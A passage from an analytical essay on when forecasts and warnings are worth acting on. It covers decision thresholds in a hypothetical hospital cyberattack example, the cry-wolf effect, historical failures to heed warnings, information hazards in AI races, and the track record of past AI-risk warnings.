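| 500 | 62.5% | Never defend | 0 | 4.5 | 30 |
| 900 | Above 100% | Never defend | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Forecasts are worth most when the choice of whether to defend is close. A defence that costs 10 should be in place all the time, like a rule that someone must identify unknown aircraft on radar. A defence that costs 900 to avoid a loss of 800 isn't worth using even if the attack is certain. Forecasters therefore have a reason to care about better defences. If engineers cut the cost of defence from 500 to 100, the first forecast goes from worthless to worth 47 without any improvement in forecasting.

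Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives a quick test of whether a forecast can beat doing nothing. Write H for the hit rate, F for the false positive rate, s for the probability of the event and r for the action threshold. The forecast has value only if

H / F > [r / (1 − r)] × [(1 − s) / s]

When defence costs 500, the right-hand side is 15. The first forecast has a ratio of 8 and fails, while the sharper one has a ratio of 18 and passes. When defence costs 100, the right-hand side is about 1.3, so both pass easily.

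The formula is harder to satisfy for rare events. If the chance of an attack were 1 percent instead of 10, the right-hand side would be about 14 even with the cheaper defence, and the first forecast would be worthless. Stephenson shows that for extremely rare events, a system can reduce average losses only if it issues warnings much less often than the events occur.

A larger possible loss can offset an attack's rarity. If an attack with a 1 percent chance would do ten times as much avoidable damage, the right-hand side falls back to about 1.3. Stephenson's result for vanishingly rare events depends on the loss having an upper limit. Much of the disagreement about warnings of AI catastrophe is over whether there is such a limit, since only someone who thinks the possible loss is practically unlimited can justify expensive action on very weak evidence.

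It may also be better to minimise extreme losses than average ones, since a hospital network might survive ten small losses but not one large one. Stephenson simulated an event that happens on one day in 30, with protection that costs a tenth of the loss. The average loss was lowest at a false positive rate of 8 percent, while extreme losses were lowest at 23 percent. Someone who mainly fears ruin should therefore tolerate many more false alarms than someone who wants to save money on average.

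### Accuracy scores and better decisions

Ranking forecasts by a general accuracy score can be misleading because a forecast's value depends on the decision it informs. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which measures how far stated probabilities were from what happened. Richardson explains that a weather forecast's skill on this score equals its overall value to a group of users whose action thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. Few real groups have thresholds spread this evenly. European forecasts of heavy rain had a Brier skill score of only 0.06, where 1 is perfect, but gave users with low thresholds up to about 60 percent of the value of perfect forecasts.

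Two recent projects tested newer weather models in this way. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, compared a machine-learning model with a conventional physics-based one on forecasts for 2021. They wrote cost functions for three decisions: whether to protect crops from frost, whether to protect people from heat, and how much wind power to promise in advance. A simulated decision-maker chose the lowest-cost action for each forecast, and they compared the resulting costs under the weather that followed.

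The two models forecast temperature about equally well on standard measures. In the frost task, using the machine-learning model for forecasts 15 days ahead lowered costs by up to 15 percent for hardy crops but raised them by up to 11 percent for crops that suffer in mild cold. The choice of model made little difference in the wind task.

The results are good evidence that models that tie on accuracy can still differ in ways that matter to users. They are weaker evidence of how large those differences are in practice, because Raeth and Ludwig made up plausible costs instead of measuring real ones, and they checked each model against a different reconstruction of the weather. They also assumed that decision-makers always respond in the best way, so their figures are for a q of 1.

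*Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026), a World Bank working paper, compared a physics-based weather model with an AI one in cities exposed to weather hazards. It accounted for losses that compound after repeated misses and trust that declines after repeated false alarms. The data were temperature and wind forecasts made five days ahead, covering roughly a year from early 2024 (*Reproducibility package for Assessing The Real-World Economic Value Of Weather Forecasts*, 2026). In some southern European cities, the physics-based model caught more events and was the better choice where protection was cheap, while the AI model raised fewer false alarms and was better where protection was expensive.

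The hospital network would see the same reversal. A cautious forecast that catches only 60 percent of attacks, but has a false positive rate of 2 percent, would be worth 40.2 when defence costs 100, less than the first forecast's 47. When defence costs 500, it would be worth 9 and the first forecast nothing. At that cost the cautious forecast would also be worth more than the sharper one, although it misses four times as many attacks.

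Olivetti and colleagues found that their results were very sensitive to assumptions about protection costs and about how losses and distrust build up. That limits how much anyone should rely on a single estimate of a forecast's value. An evaluator who leaves these factors out is still making assumptions about them.

### Can a warning pay off without changing the decision?

A warning that the network's managers ignore might still inform someone else, build support for reform, prompt preparations or show later who was to blame. Multiplying by q would then undervalue the warning if we considered only the immediate decision, but each of these benefits depends on another, later decision.

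In the simplest case, other recipients act on a warning when the main one may not. Valencia's polytechnic closed on the same red alert that the regional government was slow to use. Suppose that individual clinics bear half of the network's losses and defence costs, can protect themselves, and respond to 80 percent of warnings, while central management still responds to 30 percent. The realized value rises from 14.1 to 25.9, and all of the increase comes from the clinics' decisions.

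Other people can use a warning in ways that help only themselves. An investor who hears of the coming attack can sell shares in an affected company, but the buyer then takes the loss. Hirshleifer showed that in a market where people can trade but not produce, private foreknowledge can be very profitable to its owner and worthless to the community. In another of his examples, people could also invest in one of two future harvests. Someone who secretly knew which harvest would fail still did best by investing in that one and selling the claims to people who didn't know. Once the information was public, everyone invested in the other harvest. A warning that reaches only a few people may therefore be worth a lot to them without reducing the harm.

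A warning can also justify preparation when it does not justify full defence. In a variant of the network example, the defence that costs 500 works only if managers have already spent 50 on a backup system, and an unmistakable sign of any attack appears at the last moment. Without a forecast, the backup system isn't worth buying. After a warning from the first forecast it is, because the chance that the network will need it rises to 47 percent. This makes the forecast worth 15.5, although it was worth nothing when managers could use it only to decide whether to shut everything down.

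But the preparations help only if someone orders the shutdown when the final sign appears. If that order comes only 30 percent of the time, the preparations cost more than they save, and the same policy loses 1.3 a month.

Building support works more slowly. A warning that managers ignore this month might help persuade the board to appoint a duty officer with power to act. If the appointment raised q from 0.3 to 0.6, it would add 14.1 to the forecast's value in every later month, doubling it. Norway's law on foreign purchases of sensitive firms came about in roughly this way, and the benefit came when the authorities used the law.

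Blame is the hardest case because some people think accountability is valuable in itself. A record of who received a warning lets courts, voters and inquiries hold people responsible, but it protects against future harm only if it changes what later officials do or who holds their posts.

This reply becomes empty if it is applied too broadly, because almost any information can be linked to some later decision. It is useful only if the person claiming an indirect benefit can identify who will decide what, and roughly how likely they are to do it. A forecaster who says that a report "raises awareness" of an AI threat has not met this standard. They could meet it by saying, for example, that a hospital regulator will use the report next spring to set backup requirements, which other people could then check.

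### When a warning does harm

Free information should never have a negative expected value for a single rational decision-maker, who can ignore it if it is useless. I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967. The proof requires that the recipient interprets the information correctly and that receiving it does not itself change the danger. Warnings can do harm when either condition fails.

The managers who obeyed the first forecast when defence cost 500 are an example of the first kind of failure. The forecast was honest and fairly accurate, but they lost 21 a month because they treated a warning as an order. The opposite mistake is also possible. If defence costs only 10, the network should always keep its defences up. Managers who lowered them whenever there was no warning would lose 7.7 a month compared with ignoring the forecast, because the missed attacks would cost more than the savings.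 False alarms can also make people less likely to respond to the next warning.

A warning can increase the danger if the wrong people hear it. Bostrom (2011) uses the term "information hazards" for risks that arise when spreading true information causes harm or enables someone to cause it. For example, a public warning about a weakness in hospital software also informs attackers.

A low response probability makes this problem worse. Suppose publishing the hospital forecast raises the chance of an attack, and defence again costs 100. If the network always responds, the chance of an attack could rise from 10 percent to nearly 21 percent before the warning did more harm than good. If it responds with probability q = 0.3, the limit is only 11.7 percent. Publishing details is much riskier when defenders are slow, because attackers can use what they learn without waiting for a committee's approval.

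Information can also harm people by ruining their insurance. For example, ten hospitals might know that exactly one of them will suffer an unpreventable attack that costs 1,000. If nobody knows which, each can pay 100 into a common fund that covers the loss. A public forecast that identifies the victim ends the arrangement, because the other nine no longer have a reason to pay. The total loss is the same, but hospitals that dislike risk would all have preferred beforehand not to know. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. It stops being a reason to withhold a forecast once the victim can do enough to protect itself.

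Competition between AI developers may create another danger. *Racing to the precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can improve its chance of winning by skimping on safety, and the most advanced team always wins. Surprisingly, disaster becomes more likely in the model as the teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. A team has a strong reason to cut corners if it knows a rival is close behind, which it may learn from a forecast of AI progress.

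Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in a preliminary draft titled *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found that this result depends on how decisive a small lead is. In their model, two competitors take more risks if public information shows that they are nearly level, but compete less and spend more on safety if it shows that they are far apart. The first effect is stronger when a slight lead almost guarantees victory, which makes public information dangerous. If luck and other factors also matter, the second effect is stronger and public information makes disaster less likely.

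Emery and colleagues make the more realistic assumption, since a tiny advantage rarely settles a technological race. But neither model uses data from real AI developers, and both treat capabilities as a single number. The models give forecasters a reason to consider how rivals will react to an estimate of who is ahead, but not a general reason to keep such estimates secret.

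## Why decision-makers do not act on warnings they receive

Two organisations can have the same probability of responding to a warning for different reasons. Managers in one may not believe the warnings, while managers in the other may believe them but lack the authority to shut anything down. A better forecast might help the first organisation but would not help the second. Betts and Dahl focused mainly on leaders' psychology and the precision of warnings, but the response can also depend on who delivers the warning, who pays for the defence and who is in charge of it.

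### Believing the warning forces an unwelcome choice

George and Holl argued that taking a warning seriously burdens an official, who must then decide what to do about it. If all the options are bad, the official has a motive to demand more proof than usual.

Decision-makers may resist a warning if accepting it would force them to make a hard choice. American leaders faced such choices over Berlin in 1948 and Korea in 1950. In the spring of 1948 the Soviet Union began interfering with Western traffic to Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet occupation zone, and on 24 June it cut the land routes. If American leaders had accepted earlier that a full blockade was coming, they would have had to decide whether to risk war to stay in the city, which they had not yet done. In Korea, the United States had withdrawn its combat troops in 1949 and had left the South outside the line it publicly promised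 to defend. Officials who believed that the North was about to invade would have had to reverse that policy or accept the South's defeat. The North invaded on 25 June 1950, and President Harry Truman sent American forces within days.

Officials have good reason to set a higher threshold for acting when the response would be more burdensome, but that burden is not evidence about how likely the threat is. An official might estimate a 30 percent chance of invasion and choose not to fight over it, or might make the mistake of inferring that there will be no invasion because fighting would be unthinkable. Historical records seldom show clearly which happened.

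Costlow (2025), in *Opportunistic Aggression in the Past and Lessons for Today*, writes that before the Korean War American officials were highly alert to Soviet aggression but were looking mainly at Europe. This suggests another, simpler explanation for Korea, which is that they may have missed the danger because their attention was elsewhere. The explanation works less well for Berlin, which was in the region they were watching.

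Later in 1950, many American officials concluded that China would not enter the Korean War. *(Mis)interpreting Threats* (Ovodenko, 2007) found that even these doubters grew more worried as Chinese threats and intelligence reports came in. The prospect of an unwelcome choice may therefore make officials slower to believe a warning without preventing them from believing it.

### The warning names no action the recipient can take

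*A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of claim in warnings: knowledge claims about the threat, relevance claims about why the recipient should care, and action claims about what to do. A warning without an action claim leaves the recipient to work out a response, often in a hurry. The NYU Center on International Cooperation notes that conflict warning systems may detect early violence without explaining its causes, which makes it hard to know what would help.

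Some recipients of warnings have an obvious response available. The Cipher Brief essayist led a company's intelligence team that predicted the start of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine to within 24 hours, and the company moved its people before the war began. Governments had similar warnings, but they imposed the most consequential sanctions and sent most of the weapons only after the invasion. The essayist attributes this difference to how institutions handle warnings. An equally plausible reason is that a company can move its staff on its own authority, whereas no government had a comparably simple way to stop the Russian army.

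Telling people what to do isn't enough, however. In 2013 Radosław Sikorski and Carl Bildt, the foreign ministers of Poland and Sweden, repeatedly warned their EU colleagues that Russia would "go further" if they left Ukraine on its own. Their request was clear, and the EU had some power to meet it. The request may even have hurt their case, since someone who gives a warning and wants a particular policy can look like an advocate.

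### The messenger does not persuade

Ikani describes how other EU officials regarded Bildt and Sikorski as "Russia hawks" and dismissed their warnings as paranoid or politically motivated. American intelligence had a similar problem in Paris before the 2022 invasion. A French insider said that it was "considered to be prone to political manipulation". That reputation came in large part from the false claims about Iraqi weapons two decades earlier.

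Judging a message by its source is often sensible when time is short. Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel write in *The Effects of Source Credibility* that most theories of persuasion predict people will rely more on a source's credibility when they have little ability or motivation to examine the message. A minister with ten minutes to read a brief on an unfamiliar region has little ability to examine its claims.

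The most ambitious study of the problem is the book *Warning about War*, in which Meyer and colleagues examined warnings to the American, British and German governments and to three international organisations about the conflicts in Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. In the concluding chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, they argue that researchers have counted too many documents as warnings. Most reports on the political situation in these countries either were not written as warnings or contained warnings that were hedged or buried in routine material.

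Research has found six main influences on whether a warning persuades. Two concern the people giving it. The first is how capable and credible the diplomats and analysts inside government are, and the second is whether a few well-regarded outsiders, such as journalists or aid workers, take up the cause. The other four are the difficulty of diagnosing the case, the political stakes in the country concerned, competition from other issues, and the policies that leaders already favour.

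*When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (King's College London, 2019) reports that Meyer presents the study as a challenge to accounts that blame closed-minded leaders. The challenge is fair where the supposed warning was hedged and placed deep in a document. But the findings don't clear leaders entirely, because a crowded agenda and a favoured policy are facts about the recipient. The study also treats persuasion separately from preventive action, so it does not have to judge leaders' receptivity by whether they acted.

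### Nobody owns the response

The Cipher Brief's essayist, who spent nearly three decades in American intelligence, thinks the most consistent cause is that nobody is responsible for turning a warning into a decision, because an analyst's job ends with the warning and a policymaker's begins with the decision.

The American response to Russian election interference in 2016 is an example of this problem. In August the CIA told the White House that President Vladimir Putin had ordered an operation to damage Hillary Clinton's campaign. Officials warned Moscow, but a Senate committee later found that they had "debated courses of action without truly taking one". Officials also treated the hacking and Russia's wider political campaign as separate matters, which may have kept them from seeing the whole threat.

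Several agencies can do worse at stopping a threat than one would alone. Game theorists model this as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose any one of several agencies could stop a threat for all of them, but an agency that acts gives up 30 percent of what it gains from the threat being stopped. A single agency would always act, because it would keep the other 70 percent. With more agencies, each would prefer to leave the job to another.

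If the agencies cannot coordinate and all reason alike, each waits with a probability p that makes acting and waiting equally attractive. For n agencies, that requires the chance that all the others wait, pⁿ⁻¹, to equal 0.3. With two agencies, p is 0.3 and the chance that nobody acts is 0.3², or 9 percent. With five, p rises to 0.74 and the chance that nobody acts rises to 22 percent. Adding agencies makes failure more likely, even though any one of them could prevent it.

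Warning more recipients helps when each can protect itself, as Valencia's polytechnic did by closing its campus. The risk of inaction is greatest when one body's action would protect everyone, as with a public alert. Even clear responsibility does not guarantee timely action. Valencia's regional government was responsible for alerting the public but sent its message too late.

### Voters reward relief more than prevention

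Elected officials may neglect warnings because preventing a disaster wins them few votes. Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested this idea in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, using the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For about 3,000 counties, they compared the vote for the president's party with federal disaster spending in the three years before each election. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, so lasting differences between counties could not explain the results.

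Healy and Malhotra found that disaster relief spending won votes for the president's party, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points, and they estimate that each extra vote cost about $27,000. They also estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage in a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

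The $15 figure is uncertain, and its statistical error allows for anything from about $3 to $27. The next project would also probably save less than the average one, because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first, but even $3 would be a good return.

Why voters behave this way is less clear. They rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, but not collective relief such as clearing debris. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data cannot show whether voters undervalue prevention in particular or prefer cheques to public works. Impatience seems an unlikely explanation, because spending in the final year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years.

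Voters do sometimes support prevention, usually after a disaster. Experts described flood risk in California's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64 percent of California voters approved a measure to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control, and the measure passed easily even in places that most of the work would not protect. A disaster's effect on public opinion may not last. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern, although the two surveys asked slightly different questions.

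Publicity might also help politicians win votes for preparedness. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency, FEMA, gave 57 communities preparedness grants through a prominent local programme called Project Impact. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in those counties than elsewhere, though other differences between the places could explain this.

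Electoral incentives explain the neglect of slow, expensive preparation better than they explain failures to respond on the day of a disaster. Sending a flood alert to people's phones costs almost nothing, and no politician gains votes by sending it late.

### A few people pay and many benefit

The people who would pay for a defence usually know that they would and have good reason to oppose it. The people it would protect may be numerous and unaware of the danger, and each may have little at stake.

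The hospital network described earlier can spend 100 on a defence that avoids a loss of 800, and a warning puts the chance of an attack at 47 percent. Acting would save a net 276 on average. But if patients, insurers and other hospitals would bear four fifths of the loss, the defence would save the network only 160 of its own money in an attack. Its private action threshold is therefore 100 divided by 160, or 62.5 percent. Because 47 percent is below that threshold, its managers can understand and believe the warning and still do nothing.

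Individual officials can face the same imbalance. An essay in The Cipher Brief argues that an official who acts on a warning that proves wrong suffers visible personal consequences, while one who fails to act shares the blame with colleagues and predecessors.

Ikani reports that Italy, Germany, Greece and Cyprus long resisted warnings about Russia's intentions in Ukraine because of their economic ties to Russia, particularly in energy. Confronting Moscow would have cost these countries more than other EU members, while all members would have shared the security benefits. But commercial interests can be only part of the explanation, because disbelief was also common among people with no such interests. On the eve of Russia's intervention in Crimea in 2014, only 14 percent of 905 international relations scholars in a worldwide poll thought it likely.

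### The means or the time are lacking

Sometimes officials believe a warning and want to act but can't. The NYU Center on International Cooperation calls the gap between warning and response in some conflicts "purely logistical", because there is no capacity to respond quickly where the data show that violence is about to begin. Humanitarian agencies alone were $32 billion short in 2025.

Warnings can also come too late for an effective response. The EU's consulate in Crimea reported troop movements in January and February 2014, and Russia annexed the peninsula in March. Even a united EU would have struggled to do much in a few weeks.

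When decision-makers lack the means to act on a warning, the cause is often an earlier failure to act. After Hurricane Betsy hit New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees. The completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, and Hurricane Katrina hit in 2005. By the time forecasters could predict Katrina, it was too late to finish the levees.

A government's spending just after a disaster is a useful check on claims that it couldn't afford to act beforehand. Spain found billions of dollars for flood victims within a week, and Western governments greatly increased military aid to Ukraine once the invasion had begun. In both cases the money existed, and the disaster made politicians willing to spend it. The check doesn't work for trained staff or flood defenses, which no government can produce in a week.

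### When declining to act is right

Officials are often right not to act on a warning, because most warnings concern events that do not happen and every response uses resources that could go elsewhere. The discussion above assumes that they should have acted.

A hypothetical government receives 20 warnings, each about a threat with a 5 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000. Preventing each loss would cost 30, so the action threshold is 3 percent and every warning justifies action on its own. The government has only 150 to spend, enough to cover five threats. It defends against five successfully, but there is still a 54 percent chance that at least one of the other 15 will cause a disaster. An inquiry will then correctly find that the government received a warning and did nothing, even though it made no mistake within its budget.

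One reply is that the government should have found more money, since all 20 defences would cost 600 and save 1,000 on average. That is a good answer when money is the limit, but a weaker one when the limit is ministers' attention or the number of trained engineers, which are much harder to increase.

Acting on a warning can also make matters worse. Before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, Israeli leaders had warning but hesitated to mobilise. They knew that calling up reservists would hurt the economy, and they feared that it might encourage their enemies to prepare for war. In February 2022 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, argued that sanctions would stop deterring Russia once the West imposed them. These concerns were reasonable at the time, even though war followed in both cases.

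Caution can also be expensive. When a volcano erupted in Iceland in April 2010, authorities closed most of northern Europe's airspace under a rule that aircraft should avoid ash at any concentration. The closure disrupted travel for about ten million passengers and cost the industry more than $1.7 billion. Within days, regulators adopted limits based on the amount of ash and let many flights resume.

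These arguments justify inaction by officials who weighed a warning and had a better use for the money or time, but not by those who never considered the warning or who skipped a precaution as easy as checking an unidentified aircraft. Outsiders cannot tell these groups apart unless somebody recorded the reasons for doing nothing.

### Which causes better forecasts could ease

Better forecasts could help most when people fail to act because of problems with the warning itself. A forecast that compares the risk with and without a particular measure gives the recipient a specific decision to make. Clear probabilities and a public record of past accuracy could make an unfamiliar messenger more credible, though probably not to someone who suspects a political motive. Earlier forecasts would leave more time to prepare, which would help only if someone used it to build the missing defences.

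It is harder to predict how more accurate forecasts would affect decisions that officials don't want to make. Stronger evidence leaves less room for honest doubt, but an official who dreads the decision can keep asking for more. Greater accuracy would do little to clarify who is responsible or to change voters' preference for relief over prevention. When a few people bear the costs of acting, it would help only if it raised the estimated probability above the level at which they would act, which can be far higher than the level at which acting makes sense for society.

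Forecasts could also reduce the harm from justified inaction. If a better forecast ruled out ten of the government's 20 threats and doubled the probability of the rest, the same budget would cover half of the danger instead of a quarter. This would not require anyone to have more courage or different incentives, provided officials already spend their budget on the threats they believe are worst.

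## How false alarms affect the response to later warnings

A false alarm may make officials or the public less willing to act on the next warning. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect and disagree about how strong it is.

### Why good forecasters raise many false alarms

The better of the hospital network's two forecasts gives a warning before 90 percent of attacks and in 5 percent of quiet months. When attacks come in one month out of ten, a third of its warnings are false. If attacks came in one month out of 100, 1,000 months would contain 10 attacks and 990 quiet months. The forecast would give warnings before nine attacks and raise about 50 false alarms, so 85 percent of its warnings would be false. If attacks came in one month out of 1,000, 98 percent would be false. The forecaster is equally skilled in all three cases, but the share of false warnings rises because rarer attacks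 leave more quiet months that can produce false alarms.

Weather services have the same problem. In Japan, flood warnings preceded 95 percent of floods in 2017, up from 80 percent in 2012, but a flood followed only 41 percent of the warnings, up from 17 percent (Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima, 2025, *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties*). In the United States, about seven in ten tornadoes come with a warning, and about three quarters of tornado warnings are false alarms (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019, *Cry Wolf Effect?*).

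A low action threshold makes a high false alarm ratio acceptable. The highest tolerable ratio is one minus the threshold, which is 87.5 percent for the hospital network and 97 percent for the raisin growers. But these limits are too high if a false alarm also weakens the response to the next warning.

### The evidence for and against a cry-wolf effect

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran the classic experiments, described in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers that they would receive a strong electric shock at a set time, let them watch the clock, and then cancelled the shock. When he threatened them again, their heart rate and skin conductance showed less fear. Their fear fell more if the first threat had seemed very likely, or if the second closely resembled it. Explaining why he had cancelled the first shock did not restore his credibility.

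However, people may take an easy precaution even when they are no longer very frightened. In some versions of the experiment, volunteers had three minutes of staged warnings in which to protect themselves, and most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, examined whether tornadoes kill and injure more people in areas with more false alarms. They compared more than 20,000 American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, controlling for factors such as tornado strength and the length of advance warning. Where the local false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher. Fewer false alarms and longer warning times had about equally large benefits, so Simmons and Sutter doubted that the National Weather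 Service could save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or the reverse.

This is the best evidence that false alarms kill people, but the study did not observe anyone ignoring a warning. Places with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the analysis did not account for. A telephone survey of 804 Americans, which Joseph Trainor and colleagues published in 2015, gives some support to both explanations. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves, but their guesses about the local false alarm ratio were unrelated to the real one. The ratio can hardly have put them off directly if they didn't know it. It might have affected them through neighbours or local officials, or something else about those counties might explain the difference.

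Lim and colleagues ran four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States in 2016 and found that the false alarm ratio in a respondent's county did not predict whether they reported taking action after a tornado warning. On average, respondents thought that 39 percent of local warnings were false, but the true figure was about 87 percent. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. People mostly reported feeling relief and gratitude after a false alarm, and no more anger than during a warning.

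The surveys have weaknesses too. They relied on people's accounts of their own behaviour, and there was little contrast between places, since about 30 percent of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been false. The answers were also mixed, with 58 percent saying that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen next time and 38 percent saying that they would second-guess the next warning.

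Experiments can control the number of false alarms directly. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked volunteers to decide over many trials whether to salt a town's roads against ice, using a temperature forecast and computer advice. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports a significant but moderate cry-wolf effect among the 354 participants. Other researchers cite the experiment as evidence against the effect, because the effect it found was too small to show that reducing false alarms would improve compliance much.

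The evidence on floods is limited. Kotani and colleagues studied 127 Japanese municipalities in the floods of 2018 and found more deaths, injuries and property losses where the false alarm ratio was higher. But they had ratios for only four prefectures and gave every municipality in a prefecture the same one, so almost any other difference between the prefectures could have produced the result. The ratios also came from the 2018 floods themselves, so the researchers had to assume that earlier warnings had been about as accurate.

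Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, simulated 1,000 years of floods, assuming rather than testing that false alarms reduce trust in warnings. In their model, a community's preparedness depends equally on that trust and on its memory of past floods. A run of false alarms could leave people unprepared for a severe flood that forecasters then predicted correctly. Trust mattered most where high levees made floods rare, because people there had little memory of floods. If the model is right, the cry-wolf effect would be most dangerous for threats that nobody has experienced.

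UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that warnings with a high false alarm ratio become less effective over time at prompting early action. That probably describes some systems, such as the dam failure alarm in Carnation, Washington, which went off by mistake several times. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that "nobody's coming up", according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. But distrust does not always build up with each warning. Bushfire CRC's *Warning fatigue is not a myth* reports that fatigue reduced attention to warnings among Australians in bushfire-prone areas, but was highest at the start of the fire season and fell as the season went on.

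The evidence suggests that false alarms do make people less likely to respond to later warnings, but the effect is usually modest. It is probably larger when the same alarm fails repeatedly and responding is a nuisance. Nearly all the evidence concerns households. False alarms may affect officials and managers more, because they see every warning and have to answer for unnecessary responses. Before Hurricane Alicia hit Texas in 1983, for example, some officials who had earlier ordered evacuations that proved unnecessary chose not to recommend another, for fear of being wrong again.

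### What the effect would do to a forecast's value

Suppose the hospital network's managers respond to warnings only as often as warnings have been right. The response probability, q, is then one minus the false alarm ratio. This rule is an illustration, but it resembles probability matching, a known pattern in which people respond to an alarm about as often as they think it is right. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, examined probability matching in an experiment with 138 students, and Lim and colleagues cite later work by Bliss that found it. The managers' rule is a poor one, since even the first forecast's warnings justify a response every time.

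The table applies the rule to the three forecasts from the earlier example, with defence costing 100.

| Forecast | False alarm ratio | Value if managers always respond | q under the rule | Realized value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (80% hits, 10% false positives) | 53% | 47 | 0.47 | 22 |
| Sharper (90% hits, 5% false positives) | 33% | 58.5 | 0.67 | 39 |
| Cautious (60% hits, 2% false positives) | 23% | 40.2 | 0.77 | 31 |

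Replacing the first forecast with the sharper one now adds 17 a month instead of 11.5. About 5 of the 17 comes from better information and the rest from managers responding more often. A more accurate forecast can therefore raise the response rate without any change to the institution. The rule also reverses the order of the other two forecasts. The cautious one misses twice as many attacks as the first but is now worth more because managers believe it.

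Real people probably respond less sharply. In a survey of 640 undergraduates that Sawada and colleagues cite, the odds of taking shelter fell by nearly 1 percent for each extra percentage point in the false alarm ratio that students perceived. If managers who started with a q of 0.3 responded this way, the sharper forecast would raise q only to about 0.34. The forecast's realized value would be 20, compared with 17.6 if q had not changed. Better accuracy would still improve the response, but managers would continue to ignore most warnings.

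### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

False alarms do the most damage when the response to them is expensive or harmful. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a new influenza virus that scientists linked to the 1918 pandemic. Tests suggested that more than 200 others at the base had caught it. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million.

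Vaccinations began in October. By mid-December about 45 million people had been vaccinated, and the virus had not spread beyond the base. Officials then stopped the programme because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Epidemiologists later estimated roughly one extra case for every 100,000 vaccinations, or about 450 in all. The director of the Centers for Disease Control, David Sencer, lost his job.

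The original warning was more reasonable than this outcome suggests. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the episode for the government in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), reported that experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic ranged from about 2 to 20 percent. If a pandemic would have killed 100,000 Americans, even a 2 percent chance meant 2,000 expected deaths, which was a good reason to make a vaccine.

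It was a weaker reason to start vaccinating people in October, after a summer without any further outbreak. Officials had decided to make the vaccine and use it as a single decision, without settling in advance what evidence would make them reconsider. They could have stored the vaccine and waited. Influenza might have spread faster than clinics could vaccinate people, which was a serious argument against waiting, but it became less persuasive with each month that the virus did not appear.

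### The record of AI warnings

Critics of AI warnings often point to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first released only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

The delay might have prevented some misuse, but two recent graduates had published their own copy of the full model in August 2019, and no wave of fake text followed. The warning was mostly a false alarm about that model, but it was sound about where the technology was heading. By 2024 OpenAI was reporting that covert propaganda campaigns had used its much better models to write posts and comments, although those campaigns had attracted little attention. The company had also described the delay as an experiment,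 but the headlines about an AI "too dangerous" to release omitted this.

The March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, is harder to assess. It called on AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. No leading developer stopped, and the six months passed without a catastrophe. The letter had not predicted one in that time, so this does not refute it. It questioned whether society should risk losing control of its civilisation, but gave no date or probability, so readers could not later judge whether the warning was right or wrong.

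Some warnings have been wrong. In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on AI risk, argued that dangerous nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and would probably destroy humanity. He was about 20 and has since disowned much of his early work. Many people also warned that AI fakes would disrupt the 2024 elections. In December 2024, Meta said that AI content had made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation about elections, politics and social topics that its fact-checkers identified. Fact-checkers may miss good fakes, but they found far less AI content than people had expected.

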